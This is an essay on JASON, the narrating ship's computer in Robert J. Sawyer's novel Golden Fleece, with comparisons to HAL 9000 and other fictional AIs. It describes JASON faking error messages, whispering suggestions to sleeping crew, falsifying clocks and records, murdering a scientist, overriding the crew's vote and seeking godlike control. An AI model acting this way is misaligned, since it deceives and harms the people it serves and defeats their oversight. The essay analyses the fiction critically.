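# JASON, the Deceiving Ship's Computer in Robert J. Sawyer's Golden Fleece

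## The novel and its plot

*Golden Fleece* is a science-fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer. Its narrator is JASON, the artificial intelligence that runs the starship Argo. In the first chapter, JASON kills a crew member and makes her death look like suicide. The rest of the book follows her former husband as he tries to find out what happened, and JASON as it tries to stop him. Sawyer doesn't reveal JASON's reason for the killing until close to the end.

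### How the book came about

Sawyer, whom SF Encyclopedia's *Sawyer, Robert J* ranks among the two or three most prominent Canadian science-fiction writers, began the story for an anthology. The call for submissions, carried by the trade newspaper *Locus* in December 1982, sought fiction about life in places such as domed cities and arcologies (whole communities inside a single structure). Sawyer (1988) recalled in *The Literary Career of Robert J. Sawyer* that he missed the deadline and exceeded the 7,500-word limit. Several magazines then rejected the story. In August 1986 he entered it in the Writers of the Future contest, where the lead judge, Algis Budrys, gave it an honourable mention and wrote comments on the title page. In *Annotated Dedication and Acknowledgments*, Sawyer credits that advice for the revision that finally sold. *Amazing Stories* made the 13,000-word novelette its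 cover story in September 1988, and the sale brought Sawyer his first agent.

He finished the novel on 26 September 1989, a date he gives in *Archive for the 'Golden Fleece' Category*. Warner's Questar imprint bought it the following January and published it as a paperback in December 1990; Tor reissued it in November 1999. It won the Aurora Award, the annual Canadian prize for science fiction and fantasy. Sawyer has gone on winning that prize, most recently in August 2026 for a novel he announced in *The Downloaded 2 wins the Aurora!*

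Sawyer compared writing science fiction to making stew, and the ingredients he listed for *Golden Fleece* are a fair guide to its plot. They include a museum exhibition about the Titanic, a course in classical humanities, a television rerun of *The Ten Commandments*, a chapter on special relativity he had prepared for a school physics text, and an editorial against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

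### The ship and its computer

*Opening Chapters* (Sawyer, 1990) begins with an advertisement. The United Nations Space Agency wants 10,000 people under thirty, from every kind of work, to crew the first of its Starcologies, or space-travelling arcologies. They will survey Eta Cephei IV, a "verdant, Earth-like world" 47 light-years away. The agency has nicknamed the planet Colchis, after the country to which Jason and the Argonauts sail in Greek myth to fetch the golden fleece. The ship is named after Jason's, and the crew call themselves Argonauts.

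The Argo is a Bussard ramjet, a ship that gathers the thin hydrogen between the stars in a huge funnel-shaped field and burns it, so it does not have to carry all its fuel. Robert Bussard, who invented the design, read the novelette and commented on it. Ariel Reich, a physicist friend of Sawyer's, spent a long time working with him on the relativistic details of the flight.

According to Alex's review of *Golden Fleece* on the blog The Bookish, the official timetable is eight years to reach Colchis and twenty-one years in all for the crew, during which 104 years will pass on Earth. The gap is an effect of special relativity. Clocks on a ship moving at near light speed run slow compared with clocks on a planet, so the Argonauts expect to come home in middle age to a world where almost everyone they knew has died. When the story opens, they have been travelling for nearly two years. One reader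 on Goodreads' *Golden Fleece* page puts the date at 2177.

JASON is a tenth-generation computer, one of a class of intelligent machines that also manages affairs on Earth. It runs everything aboard the Argo, from the doors, cameras and robot forklifts to the landing craft, and it dims the corridor lights to make an artificial night. It also monitors the health of all 10,034 people aboard, using implants and sensors to track their heart rates, brain waves and other body signals. The crew still vote on the conduct of the mission, and their council chamber displays seven "great fundamental documents of human rights". Robert Runté, who reviewed the novel in 1990, was embarrassed to find the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms among them.

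### A death and an inquiry

Diana Chandler is a 27-year-old astrophysicist from Toronto whose research has produced a result that JASON wants to keep secret. JASON has already tried to talk her out of it while she slept, as it admits in the extract Sawyer chose for public readings (*Typical Passage*, Sawyer 1990). This worked for a while, and she blamed her findings on faulty equipment, but she later returned to them.

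JASON suggests that Diana verify them with instruments from the cargo holds, where nobody has been for almost two weeks. It erases her files and locks the doors behind her. Diana realises that something is wrong and argues with JASON as she walks, saying that "the people on board have a right to know". JASON releases chlorine into the corridor, sends a forklift after her and drives her into the hangar, where it starts to open the outer wall to space. She climbs into the only shelter, a lander called the Orpheus, and JASON fires its engines. Once the lander passes the overhang of the ramjet's funnel, hydrogen strikes it at nearly the speed of light, which makes the hydrogen hard radiation, and Diana dies almost at once.

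The crew hear a different story. In the official version, which the website Rust Digger quotes from the novel, Diana took the Orpheus at 0444 hours, "apparently disconsolate" because her husband had not renewed their two-year marriage contract, and "presumably committed suicide". The husband, Aaron Rossman, had been having an affair. Switzer (2021), in a review of *Golden Fleece*, calls the motive obvious and says the humans accept it. Aaron accepts it too at first, and blames himself.

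Aaron is also the ship's dock master, and the lander bothers him because the radiation readings are odd. The review *Golden Fleece by Robert J. Sawyer (Italian edition)* (2014) identifies these readings as what keeps the case open. Aaron starts to ask questions, and JASON tries to discourage him. Aaron is so reserved that JASON cannot tell what he feels even from his telemetry, a difficulty it has with nobody else. The *Book Club Guide* on Sawyer's website attributes this to child abuse and incest, which the novel reveals gradually. JASON responds by scanning Aaron's brain and building a working copy of his neural networks, which it can consult to predict what he will do next.

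JASON could kill Aaron, but James Schellenberg, in Challenging Destiny's *Golden Fleece* (2000), notes that the computer holds off because a second murder would be hard to cover up. That gives Aaron time, and he eventually gets the information that Diana died for.

During the inquiry, about two years into the voyage, the Argonauts vote on Proposition 3, a motion to abandon the mission and return to Earth. Life in a sealed ship has worn many of them down, and they are still six years from Colchis. A majority votes to turn back, but JASON cannot accept the result, for reasons the voters don't know.

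The other strand concerns four radio messages that Earth received before the Argo left, sent by intelligent beings in the direction of the constellation Vulpecula. The tenth-generation computers decided not to release the news before the launch, so none of the Argonauts knows that other intelligent life exists. JASON spends its spare capacity trying to decode the fourth message. For most of the book this looks like a digression, and some readers on Goodreads lost patience with it. Runté, more forgiving, remarked that a multitasking computer should be expected to have several projects under way, and conceded that scenes he had thought gratuitous turned out to be central to the resolution.

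### What Diana found

Runté thought that Sawyer laid out the clues neatly but that nobody would see the pattern before the final confrontation. He declined to reveal it, as have most other reviewers. The fullest account of the secret is in *AIs launch colony mission to save humanity, without telling the humans* (2019), a question reposted from a question-and-answer site. A reader who had forgotten the book's title described the plot from memory, and another user identified it as *Golden Fleece*. Memories of a novel read decades earlier can be wrong in the details, but the outline agrees with what Sawyer and other readers have revealed.

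As I remember the plot, the computers on Earth calculated that humanity was certain to destroy itself with nuclear weapons, so they organised the voyage to save a remnant. The Argonauts believe they are surveyors who will return home, but they are colonists on a one-way trip. The computers picked a genetically diverse crew to limit inbreeding. They chose a planet with no fissionable material and put none in the cargo, so that the settlers could not build nuclear weapons. They also withheld fuel and other supplies so that the settlers could not leave.

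The planet was not ready either. Automated probes had gone ahead to terraform it, or make it habitable, and Sawyer (1998) confirms in *A Golden Fleece Sequel?* that there are terraforming robots at Colchis. If the reader's account is right, the "verdant" world of the advertisement did not yet exist when the agency was recruiting people to visit it. JASON's task was to give the robots time. The Argo has been circling the outer edges of the solar system instead of flying straight to Colchis, which in this account is much closer than the crew believe. JASON has slowed every clock on board, so more time passes than the Argonauts think.

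The official timetable shows how much such a delay could achieve. The crew's twenty-one years consist of eight years out, eight years back and five years for the survey, when time would pass at the same rate on the ship and the planet. The sixteen years of flight therefore correspond to about 99 years on Earth, or roughly six to one. Each year that JASON wasted at such speeds would give the robots six years or more to work on the planet, while the crew aged only one.

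Diana notices a discrepancy in the ship's clocks and proves by experiment that they are wrong. Everything the Argonauts have worked out from the clocks is therefore wrong too, including their position, and only JASON could have tampered with every clock aboard. Anyone who pursued her result would discover the ship's false course and then the reason for it.

JASON's reasons for secrecy are partly humane. The *Book Club Guide* presents the novel's central conflict as one between Aaron, who thinks all knowledge should come out, and JASON, who thinks people need shielding from horrible truths. Here the truth is the fate of everyone the crew left behind. Sawyer brings in the story of Arthur Peuchen, whom he had learned about at the Titanic exhibition. Peuchen survived the sinking and had to live with survivor guilt once he got home. The Argonauts would be in his position, but with a whole planet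 to mourn. Proposition 3 suggests a more practical motive. Most of the crew already want to return to Earth just because they are tired of the ship, and they would be even harder to keep on course if they knew that their families were in danger and that machines had tricked them into exile. JASON believes that humanity will die out unless the voyage continues, and it considers Diana's life worth sacrificing to prevent that.

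The same concern explains why JASON hides some smaller facts. After the murder it works out who Diana's closest relative on board is but tells no one, because the answer would have shown how distantly related the Argonauts are, and somebody might have asked why.

### The ending and the sequel Sawyer dropped

Aaron works out the truth and alerts others, while JASON tries to mislead him and then to kill him. The alien transmission that JASON has been studying contains a computer virus, which forces any machine it infects to send an acknowledgement back to the aliens. JASON has no transmitter capable of doing so and cannot ignore the virus, so it crashes, and the crew learn that the message exists. The reader who recalled all this could not say exactly where in the story the crash comes. By the end, the humans have locked JASON out of control of the ship.

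The colonists are still bound for the new world, with JASON still aboard. In one of the last scenes, JASON reflects that the planet will have everything ready for them except a god. It decides to fill that role itself and begins by studying the Old Testament. Sawyer evidently still had *The Ten Commandments* in mind when he wrote this scene.

In another late scene, one of the terraforming machines sends the reply that the virus demands, then wonders whether the colonists or the aliens will arrive first. This scene is probably the epilogue, since that would explain what Sawyer has written about the sequel he once planned. He meant to call it *The Trojan War*, "trojan" as in computer virus, and in it the robots at Colchis would have recreated human minds to help them defeat the Vulpeculans, who sent the messages. The idea of recreating minds grew out of JASON's copy of Aaron, and it interested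 Sawyer so much that he dropped the rest of the sequel and wrote a different novel about simulated minds, *The Terminal Experiment* (1995), which won the Nebula Award.

Sawyer says he wanted the epilogue to be a closing twist in the manner of Arthur C. Clarke that would leave readers to imagine the sequel themselves, and denies that he wrote it to set up a second book. He started to think about one only after the novelist Orson Scott Card named *Golden Fleece* the best science-fiction novel of 1990 in his year-end summation for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*.

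## How JASON deceives the crew and what it tells the reader

JASON opens chapter one with the sentence, "I love that they trusted me blindly." The crew have little choice, because JASON keeps their files, works their doors and runs their clocks. An Argonaut who wanted to check something JASON had said would usually have to ask JASON. Most of its deceptions rely on this, and few of them involve false statements.

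### A false error message

JASON's pettiest deception appears in a passage that Switzer quotes at the start of his review. JASON needs a moment to tamper with a file before a crew member sees it, so it puts the message NETWORK BUSY/PLEASE WAIT on her screen. The network is never busy, but JASON shows everyone aboard the same message once every few months, on the principle that it "never hurts to keep one's options open". The woman has seen the message before and nothing came of it, so she assumes the delay is ordinary.

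If "every few months" means three or four times a year, JASON sends the crew 30,000 to 40,000 false messages annually. Nearly all of them hide nothing and serve only to make the occasional one that does look normal. JASON was evidently ready to deceive any of these people long before it had a particular reason to.

### From suggestion to murder

JASON began gently with Diana. In the extract that Sawyer reads in bookshops, it recalls working on her in her sleep once she became "obsessive" about her research. Although it doesn't repeat what it said, her doubts about her equipment were clever ones to plant in a scientist, because a careful researcher suspects faulty equipment first when a result looks impossible. But JASON had weakened only her confidence, and she went back to her data.

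JASON wipes the files that hold Diana's calculations and notes. This deception is aimed at anyone who might look into her death, since they would find no sign of research worth killing for. Diana doesn't seem to know the files are gone, but she still remembers what was in them, which is why JASON describes her as the one remaining "loose end".

JASON next sends Diana on an errand to the cargo holds, where, for all the reader knows, the equipment might really help her verify her results. JASON deceives her about its purpose, which she thinks is to help her. It also takes advantage of her astronomer's habit of working at night, which she keeps although she can't see the sky from inside the ship and "night" just means that JASON has dimmed the corridor lights. She therefore sets out alone, when few people are about, for decks that are deserted anyway, and she isn't worried because JASON is watching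 over her.

Once the first door bolts behind her, JASON stops pretending and uses fear to steer her. It doesn't answer when she calls its name. She decides it must be sulking and walks faster, while it turns off the lights behind her one panel at a time. After the chlorine reaches her, she runs along the corridor pounding on doors, and JASON opens only the one that leads to the hold. She smashes a camera there with a steel bar, but JASON watches her from another.

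When Diana trips in front of the forklift, JASON cuts the forklift's power, remarking that "it wouldn't do to crush her here". A crushed body among the crates would be hard to pass off as a suicide. In the hangar, JASON lets the air out and turns a spotlight on the open door of the lander Orpheus. To keep breathing, Diana climbs the ladder, her nose bleeding, and turns the airlock wheel herself. Anyone who investigated later would correctly conclude that she had boarded the lander by herself.

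### The invented suicide

The official account of Diana's death, as Rust Digger quotes it, is mostly true. It gives her age, profession and home city, the recent expiry of her marriage contract, and her husband's name and job. The false parts are the claim that she took the lander and the reason given for it, which is hedged with "apparently" and "presumably". Listeners can fill in the rest themselves, because a broken marriage is easy to understand. The publisher's description on Goodreads says that the crew offer Aaron sympathy and politely keep their suspicions of suicide to themselves. Their tact helps JASON, because they don't compare doubts about a death they avoid discussing.

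Aaron has doubts anyway, and JASON returns to the method it first tried on Diana. Aaron now lives with Kirsten, the woman he left Diana for, and the passage Sawyer reads aloud follows one night in their bedroom. JASON has to monitor two sets of brain waves and speak only when both sleepers are deep in REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. At 02:07:33 it starts to talk through the speakers in the headboard, barely louder than the air conditioner. It repeats that Diana killed herself in despair over the end of the marriage and that Aaron was to blame. Aaron flails and mutters "No". Kirsten, whom JASON has no reason to torment, sweats and draws up her knees. When her brain waves show that she is sleeping more lightly, JASON stops at once, intending to come back.

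JASON does all this in an imitation of Aaron's nasal voice. Aaron might remember being spoken to in somebody else's voice, but he could mistake words in his own voice for his thoughts. JASON excuses itself by saying that it isn't trying to change what he thinks, only "reinforcing what he was already feeling". This is a poor excuse, because JASON caused Aaron's guilt by inventing a suicide and is now using that guilt to justify deceiving him again.

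### Violence as a last resort

In the same passage JASON says it "truly did only want to use violence as a last resort". The order of events partly supports this, since JASON tried suggestion on Diana before killing her and tries it on Aaron before trying to kill him. But it seems to have skipped the obvious step of telling Diana why the secret mattered and asking her to keep it. When she promises in the hangar to say nothing, JASON immediately dismisses the promise. Its patience with Aaron is also partly due to the difficulty of hiding a second murder.

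In describing how it kills Diana, JASON says it finds the hiss of the chlorine valve "pleasing". It calls her a bitch as she nears the door it has picked for her, sounds the forklift's horn behind her, and notices how well her yellow hair stands out against the shadows. With the hangar open to space, it pauses to admire the stars. The cameras in the Orpheus fail just before she dies, and JASON regrets missing the sight: "It would have been an interesting death to watch."

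None of this proves that JASON killed her for pleasure, and it had tried something else first. But it could still have enjoyed the killing. If it did, it was a bad judge of whether it had any other options left.

Some of the cruelty may be there because a first novelist wanted a shocking opening. Alfaniel Aldavan, a reader on Goodreads, thought that JASON's voice starts out cruel, sounds superior for most of the book and loses its character towards the end. That is a reason not to base a whole reading of JASON's psychology on chapter one. But it doesn't make the "last resort" claim more convincing, because that claim is meant to excuse the murder in that chapter.

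### Reading the crew

JASON can read the people it deceives far better than they can read it. An implant in Diana's wrist reports her heartbeat, so JASON can detect her nervousness while she is still walking calmly. It knows that she fingers a small pewter cross when she is anxious, and that she wears it because it is more than 300 years old, not because she is devout. Diana can't read JASON in the same way, because it has no face or pulse and can speak in any voice it likes or stay silent. When she stares up into its twin lenses, it supposes that she can see her own frightened reflection.

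JASON can monitor people's bodies, but Alex's review notes that it often fails to see why they act as they do. It calls Diana foolish for making a false promise to a machine that can tell when she is lying. Yet she makes the promise in a hangar that is losing its air, when her readings would be erratic whatever she said. Polygraphs have the same weakness, because an honest person who is terrified can look like a liar. JASON is probably right that Diana is lying, since she has just argued that the crew have a right to know, but it could have concluded that without sensors. Its certainty is worrying because it uses the reading to rule out letting her live.

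JASON's sensors reveal much less about Aaron. They show when he is dreaming but not what he feels, and SF Encyclopedia says that JASON can't read his intentions either. Not knowing his intentions is worse for JASON, because it needs to know whether Aaron suspects it.

The story also needs the investigator to be hard for JASON to read. In *Point of View*, Sawyer (1996) warned new writers against narrators who know what every character is thinking. Such a narrator spoils a mystery by revealing who is guilty, and can't do justice to a character who is keeping a poker face. JASON is close to being this kind of narrator. Readers of *Golden Fleece* already know who the murderer is, so much of the suspense depends on how much the investigator has worked out. There would be far less suspense if JASON could find out by checking the investigator's pulse.

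JASON's sensors show it Aaron only from the outside, and he hides his feelings from everyone. To get around this, JASON uses a copy of his neural networks, which Sawyer says it consults to outwit him. It can try a situation on the simulated Aaron and see how he responds instead of guessing at his feelings. The copy also gives JASON access to the most private memories of the man investigating it. One Goodreads reader describes a second plot line in which JASON goes through Aaron's memories, and another, James Mourgos, mentions flashbacks to Aaron's search for his biological parents.

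Aaron still discovers the truth, so either JASON's copy of him was inaccurate or JASON asked it the wrong questions.

### JASON as narrator

JASON freely tells the reader about its tricks and admits to the murder at once. Runté called this "Hitchcock-like" because Sawyer shows the killing in the first five pages and then draws readers into sympathy with the killer by making it the viewpoint character. In Hitchcock's *Psycho* (1960), Norman Bates pushes a car with a dead woman in it into a swamp. When the car briefly stops sinking, many viewers catch themselves hoping it will go down. *Golden Fleece* can have the same effect when Aaron gets close to the truth, because readers see the danger from JASON's side.

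Not everyone responds this way. Alex felt a rapport with JASON even though it seemed unsympathetic. On Goodreads, Sean Randall found JASON interesting to observe but not at all lovable, and Chip disliked both the computer's perspective and its being evil. Runté's point is strongest as an account of suspense, because readers can be anxious to see whether a cover-up works and still think the murderer deserves to fail.

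Schellenberg thought that readers could generally trust JASON's facts but often had to decide for themselves what those facts meant, and that Sawyer took the idea of an unreliable narrator only so far. There is good reason to trust the facts. JASON volunteers things that a narrator trying to look good would leave out, such as the fake network messages and its wish to watch Diana die. What Aaron eventually discovers also agrees with its account of the murder.

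JASON is the only witness for much of the story. In his essay on viewpoint, Sawyer compares modern fiction to journalism, as if the author had interviewed one witness to each scene. For the murder, that witness is JASON, who has been lying to the whole crew, and the only other witness is dead.

At least one of JASON's facts is also doubtful. In the hangar, JASON remarks that the Argo will not reach Colchis for another six "subjective" years, which normally means years as the travellers experience them. This matches the official timetable. But according to the fullest account of the plot, JASON has slowed the ship's clocks. If so, the crew will live through more than six years before they arrive, and the figure is right only by the clocks JASON has falsified. A first-time reader can't know this and will believe what the crew believe.

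JASON is more openly evasive about its motive. It knows from the first page why it wants Diana dead, but it mentions only her "startling findings", and she is just as vague when she argues with it. The narrator of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) describes a murder investigation and leaves out that he is the killer, whereas JASON confesses to the murder but withholds the reason. Another reader on Goodreads, Eric, complained that a plausible explanation introduced early in the book was a long red herring, and that he missed any clues to the real one. Runté thought the clues were all there. Either way, JASON lets readers draw the wrong conclusions while telling them little that is untrue, as it did with Diana and the equipment in the hold.

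JASON is an unreliable narrator because of what it omits and how it judges its own conduct. It reports most events accurately, but its justifications, such as having "no choice" about Diana, make its actions sound more reluctant than its own descriptions of them do. It may well believe these justifications. The reader fleurette noticed how often it repeats that it is taking care of the people on board, and the *Book Club Guide* treats its position as reasonable in its own eyes. However, Sawyer (1992), in *Introduction to the Mexican edition of Golden Fleece*, called JASON a "very buggy" character. A computer with faulty judgement could be sincere about its reasons and still be wrong, so readers who trust its account of what happened in the hangar have no similar grounds for accepting that it had to happen.

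## What Sawyer and his critics say, and the comparison with HAL 9000

In 1992 the University of Guadalajara Press in Mexico planned a Spanish-language edition of *Golden Fleece*, and Sawyer wrote an introduction for it. The edition never appeared, but he put the introduction on his website and reprinted it in *Sawyer on Science Fiction*, a collection published in September 2026. In the introduction, he calls the novel "in large measure, a parable" about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and traces JASON to a talk by the computer scientist David Parnas that he heard at the University of Toronto.

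### Parnas and the missile shield

When President Reagan proposed SDI in March 1983, he asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons that shot the warheads down. Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to defence research in general. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the programme on computing. He resigned within weeks and sent eight short essays with his letter.

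Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, contrasts software with older kinds of engineering. A little more weight on a bridge bends it a little more, so tests at a few loads are a good guide to the loads in between. A program has too many separate states to test them all, and a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore release software that still has errors and correct them as they turn up. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

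A missile shield would get no such period of correction. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and its designers would have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. The war would be over before anyone could find and fix a mistake. Parnas concluded that even if the system worked, nobody could have good grounds to believe beforehand that it would. Sawyer's summary is a little stronger, since he has Parnas saying that SDI was fundamentally impossible. Parnas (1987) explained in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* that he resigned because nobody could build a system "that we could trust".

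Parnas didn't expect artificial intelligence to help. Many AI programs of the time ran on rules of thumb that researchers had collected from human experts, and when a program couldn't handle a case, they added another rule. Parnas thought this made these programs even harder to predict than ordinary ones. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

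The Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy disagreed. In a letter, McCarthy (1985) dismissed the idea that computer science gave critics any basis for predicting failure, and argued that simulated battles could be harder on the system than a real attack. That is a fair reply to the complaint about testing, but a simulation contains only the tricks its designers have thought of. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) took a position closer to Parnas's, that reliable software for the job might be impossible. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the shield, so the question was never settled.

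JASON's crash fits Parnas's argument well. The alien message is an input JASON's designers could not have foreseen, and JASON fails the first time it receives such an input. The murder fits less well, because Parnas worried about software that wouldn't do its job, whereas JASON does its job competently for almost two years, including lying to the crew. As a parable about SDI, the novel is more about the danger of entrusting human survival to a computer than about ordinary bugs.

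### Is JASON faulty, or just wrong?

The *Book Club Guide* treats JASON's view as reasonable. It asks readers whether JASON or Aaron was right, and which of them Sawyer thought was right. These questions suggest that JASON had not simply broken down, but Sawyer also called JASON "very buggy".

The two descriptions are compatible if the bug is in JASON's instructions or assumptions. Parnas similarly pointed out that a mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that the program matches its specification, which may be wrong. A computer instructed to preserve humanity by any means could follow its instructions perfectly and still kill Diana.

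JASON's case for killing her depends on several claims, including that humanity will die out unless the voyage continues. If that's true, it matters a great deal, and a reader who rejects JASON's conclusion still has to say what should have happened instead. JASON also claims that the crew would abandon the mission if they knew the truth, but it never tests this, and it isn't obviously true. The Argonauts vote to go home partly because they think they have a home to go to. If they knew the truth, some would no doubt want to turn back and rescue their families, but others might decide that Colchis was now the only sensible destination.

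JASON's secrecy also makes its mistakes harder to correct. JASON reasons fairly well, but it lets nobody else examine its assumptions. Software becomes more reliable because its users notice when something is wrong. Diana noticed that the clocks were wrong, and JASON killed her for it. The clocks were wrong on purpose, but anyone who found a real error in JASON's plan would have run the same risk. I think this is a better link between Parnas and the plot than the one Sawyer gives.

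### Why not Asimov's laws?

Readers of *Golden Fleece* kept asking Sawyer about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would cause such harm, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Sawyer (1991) replied that no real computer had anything like these laws and that he didn't expect any to get them.

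Asimov had assumed that intelligent robots would arrive fully developed, so their makers could build the same rules into all of them. Sawyer thought that AI was arriving in small steps, and gave the example of ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Nothing in its code stopped its questions from reopening an old emotional wound, but it seemed too primitive to need safeguards. Sawyer asked who would decide which later program was the first to need them. He didn't expect businesses to add safeguards voluntarily, given the record of the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. He didn't expect them from the armed forces either, because the armed forces paid for much of the research and wanted machines that could harm the enemy.

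The industrial examples prove less than Sawyer wanted. Car makers resisted safety rules, but governments imposed them anyway, and by 2007 something similar was starting to happen with robots. In *Robot Ethics*, an editorial for the journal *Science*, Sawyer (2007) reported that South Korea had established a Robot Ethics Charter and that Japan had issued policies for household robots. His objection had also changed. He now doubted that written rules could control complicated machines at all, because a machine will carry out its program whether or not the results are what people wanted.

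JASON illustrates this later objection better than the earlier one. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov's robots work out a further law that puts humanity as a whole ahead of any individual. JASON could have cited that law as its reason for killing Diana, so the trouble with JASON isn't that it lacks a rule about protecting people.

In Sawyer's comic television sketch *Robot J. Sawyer* (1998), a robot from the year 2020 tells its interviewer that the Laws of Robotics constrain it about as much as the Ten Commandments constrain her.

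### JASON and HAL

Any murderous ship's computer invites comparison with HAL 9000, from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. HAL runs the Discovery, which is travelling to Jupiter in the film. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna system, but the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, can find nothing wrong. They go where HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL then kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and tries to shut Bowman out of the ship. Bowman gets back in and disconnects it. He learns only then, from a recorded message, that the mission is following a signal from an alien monolith on the Moon.

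The names also seem to match. Moving each letter of IBM back one place in the alphabet gives HAL, and moving each forward one place gives JCN, which sounds roughly like "Jason". Clarke always denied that he had meant anything by HAL's letters. In *AI and Sci-Fi*, a talk from about 2002, Sawyer said he hadn't believed Clarke until somebody pointed out the same pattern in his own book. The Greek myth already gave Sawyer a good reason to choose the name JASON.

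Clarke gave his fullest explanation of HAL's behaviour in the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), in which HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, revives the computer and works out what went wrong. HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately, without distorting or concealing it, but officials had ordered it to hide the reason for the mission from Bowman and Poole. HAL could not do both, but if the astronauts were dead, it would have nobody to deceive and could finish the mission alone. On this account, most of the blame belongs to the people who gave the orders.

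JASON doesn't have HAL's excuse that humans told it to lie, because the tenth-generation computers made the plan themselves. Lying doesn't seem to strain it either, since it sends the crew false messages just to keep them used to the idea. HAL breaks down because it has to keep a secret, but JASON could apparently have kept its own for the rest of the voyage if Diana hadn't checked the clocks.

In the 1984 film of *2010*, the astronauts need HAL's help to escape from Jupiter, but the escape will probably destroy the Discovery and HAL with it. Some of them want to keep this from HAL in case it refuses. Chandra tells it the truth, and HAL thanks him and carries on. JASON gives the same reason for withholding the truth from the Argonauts, though in this case the computer is deceiving the humans. JASON never tries telling them the truth, as Chandra does with HAL, although one invented scene can't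 show that they would have behaved as well as HAL.

Sawyer explains HAL very differently. He thinks HAL was right when it told Bowman, before being disconnected, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." In his reading, the monoliths are AIs that replaced their biological makers long ago. They taught ape-men to use tools so that the ape-men's descendants would one day build thinking machines, and they wanted to meet HAL. When Bowman turns up instead, they don't know what to do with him, so they put him in a sort of hotel room until he dies.

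This reading is ingenious, but it stops just before the end of the film, when the dying Bowman turns into the Star Child, a glowing infant that returns to Earth. It would be strange to transform him this way if he were an unwanted guest. Clarke's novel also describes the monolith builders as living creatures who moved their minds into machines and later gave up machines too. Nothing in the film suggests that HAL knew any of this, and even if the monoliths wanted to meet HAL, that wouldn't mean it had good reasons for killing the crew. Still, it's curious that Sawyer defends HAL's judgement but calls his own computer buggy.

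HAL kills four of the five people in its care. JASON has 10,034 in its care, kills Diana and later tries to kill Aaron. Killing a smaller share doesn't necessarily make JASON more restrained, because its mission is to deliver a breeding population to Colchis and it needs a living crew to do that. HAL can reach Jupiter with everyone dead. JASON therefore has to control its crew by other means, and with so many people aboard, there are more chances for someone to find it out.

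Schellenberg, in Challenging Destiny, thought Sawyer first set his book apart from *2001* through its narration. HAL was probably the most interesting character in the film, and Sawyer cunningly let his own computer tell the story. JASON explains itself at length, while viewers see HAL only from outside, as a red lens and a calm voice, which is partly why Clarke and Sawyer could explain HAL so differently. Orson Scott Card considered JASON the deepest computer character in science fiction, though a first-person narrator has a considerable advantage over a voice in a film.

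Schellenberg also saw parallels in how the two stories end, perhaps including what happens to the computers, but thought the endings meant entirely different things. Kubrick and Clarke turn a man into something new, but in Schellenberg's view Sawyer retreats from that and seems to imply that humanity can survive with all its flaws and doesn't need a Star Child.

That is true of the humans in *Golden Fleece*, but JASON's ambition is to become the god of Colchis. The plan has some of the same menace as the end of Clarke's novel, when the Star Child looks down at Earth, now in its power, and wonders what to do next. HAL's last scene in *2001* is much sadder. HAL tells Bowman that it's afraid, and its mind fades as he removes its memory.

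Sawyer had the endings of Clarke's *2001* and *Rendezvous with Rama* in mind for his epilogue. He thought both were better left without the sequels Clarke later wrote.

### Other machines that know best

Science fiction had imagined overprotective machines well before HAL. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so literally that they stop people from doing almost anything. When their creator, Sledge, tries to shut them down, they operate on his brain to remove the knowledge he would need. JASON's whispering to Diana in her sleep is a gentler attempt at the same thing. Sawyer pointed out that Williamson's story appeared two years after Hiroshima, when a machine with built-in morality had an obvious appeal. *Golden Fleece* also grew out of fear of nuclear war, and Sawyer knew Williamson's story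 by the time of his talk, but he doesn't name it as a source.

D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) is closer to SDI. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer uses them to force peace on the world. Colossus makes its threats openly, whereas JASON and its fellow computers rely on keeping their control secret.

AUTO, the autopilot of the starship Axiom in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), has a secret much like JASON's and keeps people away from Earth because of it. Centuries earlier, the company that runs the ship concluded that Earth was beyond saving and ordered AUTO never to return. When a robot brings a living plant aboard, proof that Earth can support life again, AUTO tries to get rid of it. But AUTO is following a human order, which it shows the captain when he insists, while JASON helped to keep its secret from the start and kills to protect it. I know of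 no evidence that Pixar's writers had read *Golden Fleece*.

### From JASON to Webmind

Sawyer continued to expect trouble from intelligent machines for some time. *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (Sawyer and Dewdney, 1999) discusses Kurzweil's prediction of a peaceful future for humans and thinking computers. Sawyer admired the book but thought Kurzweil had a blind spot. Our ancestors had outcompeted the Neanderthals, and Sawyer suspected that if people built machines that could outthink them, the two would come into conflict and the people would lose. He also thought a computer like HAL was still a long way off.

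In 2009 Sawyer published *Wake*, the first book of a trilogy in which the World Wide Web becomes a friendly conscious mind called Webmind. In Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer*, he blamed writers for teaching the public that computers are evil and admitted that he had done his "fair share" of it in earlier books. He now wanted to imagine how people could keep their freedom and individuality without being the most intelligent beings on the planet. In Lightspeed's interview *Robert J. Sawyer*, he said it would be foolish to believe that any future AI would be benign. But he thought that if science fiction portrayed only hostile AI, that could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

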